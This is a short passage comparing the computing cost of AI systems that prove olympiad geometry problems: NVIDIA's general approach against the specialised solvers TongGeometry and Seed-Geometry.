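The general approach can require much more computing. NVIDIA's system generated 227 million tokens and used 479 hours of graphics-card time to prove Problem 2. TongGeometry's slowest problem in IMO-AG-30 took 38 minutes on one consumer card, and Seed-Geometry solved the 2025 geometry problem in two seconds after a person had translated it. The problems and hardware differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a specialised solver still needs far less computing once someone has translated the problem.
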